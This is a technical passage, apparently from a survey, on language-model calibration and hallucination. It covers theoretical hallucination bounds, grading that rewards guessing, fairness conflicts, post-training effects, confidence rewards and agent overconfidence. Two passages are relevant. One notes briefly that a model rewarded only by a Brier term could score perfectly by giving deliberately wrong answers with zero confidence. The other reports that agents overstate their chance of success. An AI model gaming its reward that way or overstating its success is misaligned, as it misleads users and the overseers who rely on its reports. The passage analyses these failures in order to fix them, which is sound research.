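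Most of the evidence comes from questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues say that longer answers matter more in practice and have not been studied enough. A method that performs best on trivia questions might fail on a longer answer, such as a one-page biography.

A biography is usually only partly correct. It might contain twenty claims, of which seventeen are true. From a single confidence score for the whole text, the reader can't tell which three to check, and the evaluator has no obvious label to compare the score with.

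Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about a single detail. Suppose one token in a 200-token biography, part of a date of birth, has a probability of 0.2, and every other token has a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.982, only slightly below the 0.99 it would be if that token were as probable as the rest.

Semantic entropy can overstate uncertainty when answers are long. Ten sampled biographies will nearly always differ in some detail, so none fully implies another and each forms its own group. The entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether the scientist is famous or obscure.

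One remedy is to split the text into separate claims and estimate the uncertainty of each. For example, an evaluator could count how many of ten other sampled biographies support the stated date of birth. This makes each check similar to a short factual question, but checking twenty claims against ten samples takes 200 comparisons for a single page. The method also depends on splitting the text correctly and deciding how to treat biographies that don't mention the date. If all ten samples repeat the same wrong date, the claim will look as certain as Sydney did.

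## What theory proves about calibration, error and fairness

The comparisons so far cover only the models, questions and prompts that researchers tested, but a mathematical proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet. Theorists have proved that certain models must make errors, that common grading methods reward guessing, and that some definitions of fairness conflict. Each proof applies to a real chatbot only if the chatbot meets the proof's assumptions.

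### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes ideal conditions: the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one such fact, and the world doesn't change.

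The argument uses an old statistical estimate. Suppose 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear only once in the collection. Then about 20% of the facts in further documents of the same kind will be new. A model that predicts such text well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

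Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ F₁ − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here F₁ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of documents. A perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time if F₁ is 20%, n is a million, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. With only a thousand falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.3, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

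The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in text. Without the second assumption, the third term grows with the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for base models to hallucinate about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent false ones. The lawyer's made-up precedent may also need a different explanation, such as that the model stores case names less reliably than a database would.

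### From writing to judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this work to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". Their main idea is that writing valid statements is harder than judging whether a statement is valid. They prove it by turning the model into a judge:

1. Divide the plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors.
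2. Build a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
3. Have the judge accept a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
4. Compare the judge's error rate on this test with the model's error rate when it writes.

The result is

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

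where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives them.

One of the two kinds of mistake the judge can make is accepting an error, which happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting it adds less than half as much to the judging error as the model's probability of producing it adds to the writing error.

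The judge can also reject valid responses. The model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. If δ is small, the model gives all the responses below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Any of that probability that isn't on valid responses must be on errors.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it has never read about and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is therefore wrong about the valid half of the test, an error of 50%. If the training text always gives a date, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

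For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues recover a bound close to the earlier one. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where S is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The smaller terms matter unless the training set is very large. With δ at zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of only 7.7% for a million examples, but 18.9% for a billion. They also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about S, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

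Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so "out of" gives it no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

### Why the bounds don't cover a model that abstains

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models because developers train them to predict well. If a model gave too much total probability to the responses above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should already have removed most of the gap.

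Post-training can widen the gap again. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes an error. If the training text contains only answers, the model gives all its probability to a response that never appears in the text. Then δ is 1, and the lower bound falls below zero.

Kalai and Vempala leave abstention out of their analysis. Kalai and colleagues include it, but a model with a small δ abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. Neither result gives a minimum error rate for a model trained to abstain when unsure. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

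Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that aligned models shouldn't hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". By "calibrated" they mean that the model's probabilities match the frequencies of statements in text. Suppose a chatbot gives only the birthdays it knows, with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It predicts the text of obituaries poorly, because they state birthdays it doesn't know, but its confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated. The theorems are therefore not an argument against asking chatbots to report their confidence honestly.

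The two kinds of calibration also need different evidence. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, which is evidence about its confidence in answers but not about δ. To estimate δ, an auditor would first have to count the plausible errors, which is easy for birthdays but very hard for open-ended text.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. Its first proof lists all the models and defines a "truth" that differs from each model's output on at least one input. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask, and its definition of hallucination includes answering "I don't know". The paper's proof that each model fails on infinitely many inputs contains a mistake. It uses k mod (k +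 1) to return to every model repeatedly, but that expression always equals k, so the proof reaches each model only once.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

The grading argument requires far weaker assumptions. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that assigns a 60% probability to its answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so it should guess, and the same is true at 1%.

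Now suppose abstaining still scores 0 but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. The table shows the expected score when p is 60%.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
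|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

This holds for any model, whatever its design or training data. To conclude that grading causes hallucinations, we also have to assume that developers select or train models for higher scores, which they plainly do. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

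They propose that evaluators state the threshold and the penalty in each question, to make clear when a guess is worth making. They want this in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. An evaluator can check this without asking the model for a probability.

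The 2026 paper tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: without / with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
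| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cares about an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the prompt includes the penalty for errors, the check raises every score. But it also raised all four scores when errors lost a point and this wasn't in the prompt, so most of the incentive to include the check seems to come from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust to it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

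### Objections to confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues raise some objections themselves. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model could follow one in a test and still give confident guesses in ordinary conversation. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstention also leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "probably 1848".

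A single threshold also gives only coarse information about confidence. At t = 0.75, it makes no difference whether the model is 76% or 99% sure. Evaluators can fix this by using many thresholds. Put the scores on a scale where a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, and let a model with confidence q answer whenever q exceeds t. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

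(1 + y)/2 − (q − y)²/2

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is half the squared error that goes into the Brier score, so averaging over thresholds rewards honest confidence.

Models may also fail to follow the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models, each at three stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. An evaluator who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that the models were careful.

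Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the models' failure to follow the threshold. Moon also told them the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it under the stated rule. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so model size may partly explain the failure.

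A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by comparing a recalibrated confidence score with t. This guarantees that the system never answers more questions when t rises, but not that it chooses well which questions to answer. When Moon recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, this method did worse at t = 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) proves that when there are only two possible answers, a learner gains nothing from abstaining at any threshold up to 0.5. Intuitively, the better of two guesses is right at least half the time. At higher thresholds, abstention can at best halve the expected loss at a threshold of 0.75 and cut it to a fifth at 0.9, and for some learning problems it helps much less. The proof assumes noise-free labels and considers the worst case, so it doesn't predict a chatbot's score. But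 an evaluator who sets a threshold of 0.5 on true-or-false questions shouldn't expect a sensible model to abstain.

### Does scale fix calibration over long texts?

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared two averages of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. The average over human-written text is the log loss, and the average over text the model generates is its entropy. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, so this kind of calibration doesn't involve right answers. Generated text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

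*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy drifts upwards as models generate longer texts, probably because each odd token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors build up.

To predict whether scale would help, Cao and colleagues analysed a toy model whose output goes wrong whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a one-off token after m training tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at about 1.5 for computer code and about 1 for two collections of ordinary text. Ten times more data should therefore cut the chance by slightly more than half for code, but barely change it for text.

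Measurements on four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, roughly agreed. In the two newer families, calibration error scaled as model size to the power −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. At those rates, halving the error requires a model about 200 times larger for text and 7 times larger for code. In the two older families, the error on text hardly changed with size. The link between α and the rate of improvement is tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

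Chatbots can still write long, coherent answers because post-training and cautious sampling reduce entropy. But both also raised the log loss on human text, which means the model covered less of what people might write. Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, entropy can be reduced without raising log loss. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how much entropy would follow if the model chose it. It assumes developers can accurately predict this future entropy and needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, so nobody could run it in practice.

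### Calibrated scores with unequal error rates

Calibration can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a language model reads medical notes and gives each patient a probability of having a disease, and doctors order a biopsy if that probability is above 0.5. Two groups have 600 patients each. The model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and both are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
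|---|---|---|
| Share who have the disease | 50% | 30% |
| Score 0.8: ill / healthy | 240 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| Score 0.2: ill / healthy | 60 / 240 | 100 / 400 |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 20/420 = 4.8% |
| False negative rate | 60/300 = 20% | 100/180 = 55.6% |

A healthy patient in group A is about four times as likely to have an unnecessary biopsy as one in group B. An ill patient in group B is almost three times as likely to have their illness missed as one in group A.

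Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the conflict follows from an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that has the disease, PPV is the share of flagged patients who have it, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV (80% in the example) but different values of p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the test produces no false positives or flags no ill patients.

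Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 that doesn't need a threshold. Let a be the average score of ill patients and b the average score of healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average in a group equals p, so

pa + (1 − p)b = p, or equivalently b = p(1 − a + b).

If two groups have different base rates p but the same a and b, the equation can hold in both only if b = 0 and a = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly.

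This conflict was at the centre of a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

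Using different thresholds doesn't remove the conflict. Doctors could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.8% by ordering biopsies for a random 24% of its high-scoring patients. They would then miss 81% of the ill patients in group A, compared with 56% in group B, and patients with the same risk would get different treatment.

These proofs use only counts of people, so they apply to language models as well as to other scoring systems. If a benchmark requires calibration within groups as part of truthfulness and equal error rates as part of fairness, no imperfect model can meet both requirements when base rates differ. More training won't help, so the evaluator has to decide which requirement matters more for the particular use.

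### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for every group an evaluator checks and still be wrong where those groups overlap. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.6 to 100 patients, split equally among young women, older women, young men and older men. The disease affects 80% of the young women and older men, and 40% of the older women and young men. The score is right on average for women, men, the young and the old, but it is off by 20 percentage points in each of the four subgroups.

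Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. The basic algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the score differs too much from the actual rate, changes those scores to the actual rate, and repeats until it finds no such gap. Correcting a gap of g that affects a share w of all people lowers the Brier score by wg². The Brier score is always between 0 and 1, so the process must end. If each gap is at least 0.1 and affects at least 1% of people, the algorithm makes at most 10,000 corrections.

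Multicalibration gives small groups more reliable scores without requiring a separate model for each, but it doesn't equalise error rates. The scores in the biopsy example are already perfectly calibrated in both groups, so the algorithm wouldn't change them. Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee useful scores. If the two groups were the only ones that mattered, giving every patient in group A a score of 0.5 and every patient in group B a score of 0.3 would satisfy it.

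Someone also has to choose the groups, and each group needs enough people with known outcomes. This is manageable for hospital records that include age and sex. It is harder for a chatbot, which often has little information about its users and gets questions on every subject. If the recorded outcomes are biased, for example because doctors miss the disease more often in one group, multicalibration will reproduce that bias.

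## How training and tool use change calibration

Post-training can make a model's answers more useful but its confidence less accurate. In the best-known example, from 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. It recorded the probability the model gave to each option, A to D, on every question, then checked how often options with a given probability were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards.

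The second figure probably understates the problem for users, who see only the answer the model chose. Suppose a model answering four-option questions gives its chosen option 95% and is right 80% of the time. It overrates that option by 15 percentage points and underrates the other three by a total of 15 points, so the average gap over the four options is only 7.5 points. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.20 for the chosen answers of four smaller post-trained models, and 0.09 to 0.10 when averaged over the options.

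OpenAI also found that post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so an evaluation of truthfulness based on that score alone would have shown only an improvement. OpenAI's comparison of the same model before and after post-training is good evidence that post-training caused the change in calibration, but it doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible.

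### Which stage does the damage?

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at each stage of training. The models predicted the next token of ordinary text, produced the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answered MMLU questions.

The pretraining experiments used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. Calibration generally improved with size and with longer training. On MMLU, all eight models did little better than chance, but the larger ones were less confident and so had a lower expected calibration error.

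The post-training experiments used LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, and trained it on instructions paired with good responses, a stage known as instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. This generally raised ECE, and further passes through the data raised it more. Responses generated by a language model increased ECE more than the same number written by volunteers. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, limited the increase. With LoRA, further passes often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

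Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from ranked responses which ones people prefer, and the language model is trained to get high scores from it. In this study, GPT-4 ranked the responses. ECE barely changed, and they conclude that RLHF may do no further harm to calibration after instruction tuning. But they used LoRA for this step too, which may have limited the damage from RLHF as it did for instruction tuning.

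*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) links miscalibration to preference training instead. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

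Each study follows a single base model through training, so they isolate training as the cause. Their different data and measures may explain why the findings conflict on which stage is responsible. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of a single token, while the Mistral comparison grouped answers by meaning.

### How training could produce overconfidence

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but DPO uses a loss that isn't proper. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains the Mistral results by this difference.

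A proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration, though, because it rewards accurate probabilities only on the training text. A model trained for several passes over a small dataset can become nearly certain of responses it has already seen. That would explain why LLaMA's calibration worsened with further passes.

Xiao and colleagues blame preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A model that reproduced this preference would choose A 70% of the time, but preference training pushes the share much higher. The standard training objective rewards responses that people prefer and penalises drift from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, and the rewards fit people's preferences exactly, the best trained model has

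P(A) / P(B) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model chooses A 70% of the time. When β is 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1 and the model chooses A 99.98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. They call poor calibration after preference training a universal issue, but they deliberately chose four badly calibrated models for their experiments and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent.

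Right-or-wrong rewards could cause overconfidence in another way. Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As with exam-style grading, a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. The reward also discourages varied answers. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives the first answer a fraction s of the time earns 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) on average, which is highest when s is 1. The trained model would therefore give the first answer every time and be right 60% of the time, but an evaluator who measured agreement among its samples would conclude that it was certain.

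### Does stated confidence suffer too?

A reward based only on whether an answer is correct does not directly push the model's stated confidence up or down, but RLHF can. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured responses with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model's stated confidence before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

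Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Training raised the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose by more. The trained model's scores (an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50) are what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, which is its accuracy plus its ECE.

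The trained model's token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens a probability of almost 1 when it writes them. The token probabilities still held some information about which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on the other datasets, compared with 0.50 on both for stated confidence.

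Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. An evaluator can't assume that either signal stays calibrated after post-training and should test both.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depended on the stated confidence q:

R = c − (q − c)²

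where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. A model that states p scores p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model averages −0.40 by stating 100% confidence and 0.09 by stating 30%.

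The reward for correctness is also needed. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with log loss would bring this problem back, even with the correctness reward. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

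The table shows the results. The classifier in the third row is a second language model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
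| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other datasets. The gain in calibration carried over only partly to new tasks, where the ECE was still large at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

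Training on maths problems gave similar results. Adding the Brier term to the right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed at about 73%. Damani and colleagues also tried a short warm-up on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On new tasks, this gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the right-or-wrong reward.

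Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found a much larger loss of accuracy when they used the same reward to train three small models to answer questions with a search tool. Accuracy was lower than with the right-or-wrong reward in eight of nine comparisons, in one case 22.3% instead of 43.1%.

The formula suggests a reason. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for a deliberate mistake with zero confidence. The reward therefore gives a model little incentive to find the right answer to hard questions.

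Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart. A right answer earns 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −bq², where a and b are positive constants. Even the least confident right answer therefore earns 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. (Honest confidence is still the best report if a equals b.)

With this reward, accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons and fell by less than one percentage point in the other three, but calibration improved less than with the plain Brier term. For the model whose accuracy had halved, ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303 with the new reward and to 0.091 with the plain Brier term.

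### Repairing a model after preference training

Developers who download an open model often can't change how it was trained, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to fix the calibration of a finished model. They fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the right answers, computing the loss only on the answer. They report that this greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises confidence in right ones.

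On new questions from the same exams, ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam that wasn't in the training data, ECE fell from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy also rose. Temperature scaling, which takes much less compute, did slightly better on ARC-Challenge for two of the four models. ARC-Challenge is a fairly easy test of whether the gains carry over, because it is also multiple-choice.

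A second version also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. It raised one model's accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, but its ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.02 for the first version. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the calibration penalty alone, the model moved towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model's confidence to adjust that of a post-trained model, without needing labeled answers. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 0.252 to 0.054. The pretrained model can come from a different company. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the method reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070.

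### Does longer reasoning help?

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning improves calibration. Damani and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were overconfident and could become more so with deeper reasoning, while Yoon and colleagues found that slow thinking improved calibration. Abbasli and colleagues found that reasoning before rating confidence helped DeepSeek-R1 but hurt GPT-5.2.

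Part of the conflict may come from what the model reasons about. Reasoning towards an answer can make it look settled, as happened with the token probabilities on HotpotQA. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a theoretical reason why this reasoning could hurt calibration. It explains the calibration of base models by assuming that a model represents how likely each possible answer is before it starts writing. This assumption can fail when the model has to work out the answer as it writes.

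Reasoning about whether the answer is right seems to improve calibration. Damani and colleagues prompted the same trained models with and without an instruction to analyse their uncertainty. For the model trained with the Brier term, the analysis lowered ECE from 0.09 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.21 on the other datasets. For the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, it lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others. Changing the reward therefore lowered ECE much more than adding the analysis did. The analysis also made responses about twice as long.

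Comparisons between commercial reasoning models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Scale AI found that OpenAI's o1 was right 8.0% of the time with an average stated confidence of 93%. The later o3 was right 20.3% of the time with an average confidence of 55%, a large improvement that can't be credited to longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was right 13.4% of the time with an average confidence of 96%.

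### Agents that search and run code

An agent's confidence has to cover a whole series of actions, any of which can go wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. The differences weren't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

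*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate for all three methods it tested. It suggests this happens because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it, which fits the weak performance of reviews after the task. The scores were still useful for ranking tasks by risk, but they would have to be recalibrated before being used as probabilities.

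Xuan and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the tool. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct web search for factual questions and a program that runs Python code for maths. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three conditions: without the tool, with the tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table gives the model's average confidence in these wrong answers.

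| Test | Tool | Without tool | With tool | After training with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised models' confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not.

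The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because it paired search only with factual questions and code only with maths. The model was also small and not very good with the code tool. Before the extra training, using the tool cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so the lower confidence may partly reflect many failed programs. The model's confidence in its wrong maths answers was still almost 90%.

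*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains a separate calibrator on records of an agent's past tasks, without changing the agent. The calibrator uses 48 features of each record, mostly computed from token probabilities. These include the model's confidence at the first and last steps, how it changes between steps, and how unstable it is within each step. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability of success between 0 and 1. A simple calibrator suits this task because records of agents' work are expensive to collect. In tests with 100 to 400 records, it performed better than neural networks and varied less between runs.

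The table shows the ECE on three sets of questions: simple facts, graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Method | Simple facts | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities at the last step | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Calibrator on the whole record | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

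On Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC rose only from 0.614 for stated confidence to 0.644 for the calibrator. Most of the improvement in calibration must therefore come from lowering confidence across the board on a test where the agent usually fails. This corrects dangerous overconfidence but helps only a little in identifying the few tasks where the agent succeeded.

The calibrator can also fail on new kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues trained one on simple factual questions, and it did well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070. On GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA itself. A calibrator trained on a multiple-choice exam did even worse on Humanity's Last Exam, with an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for one trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself.

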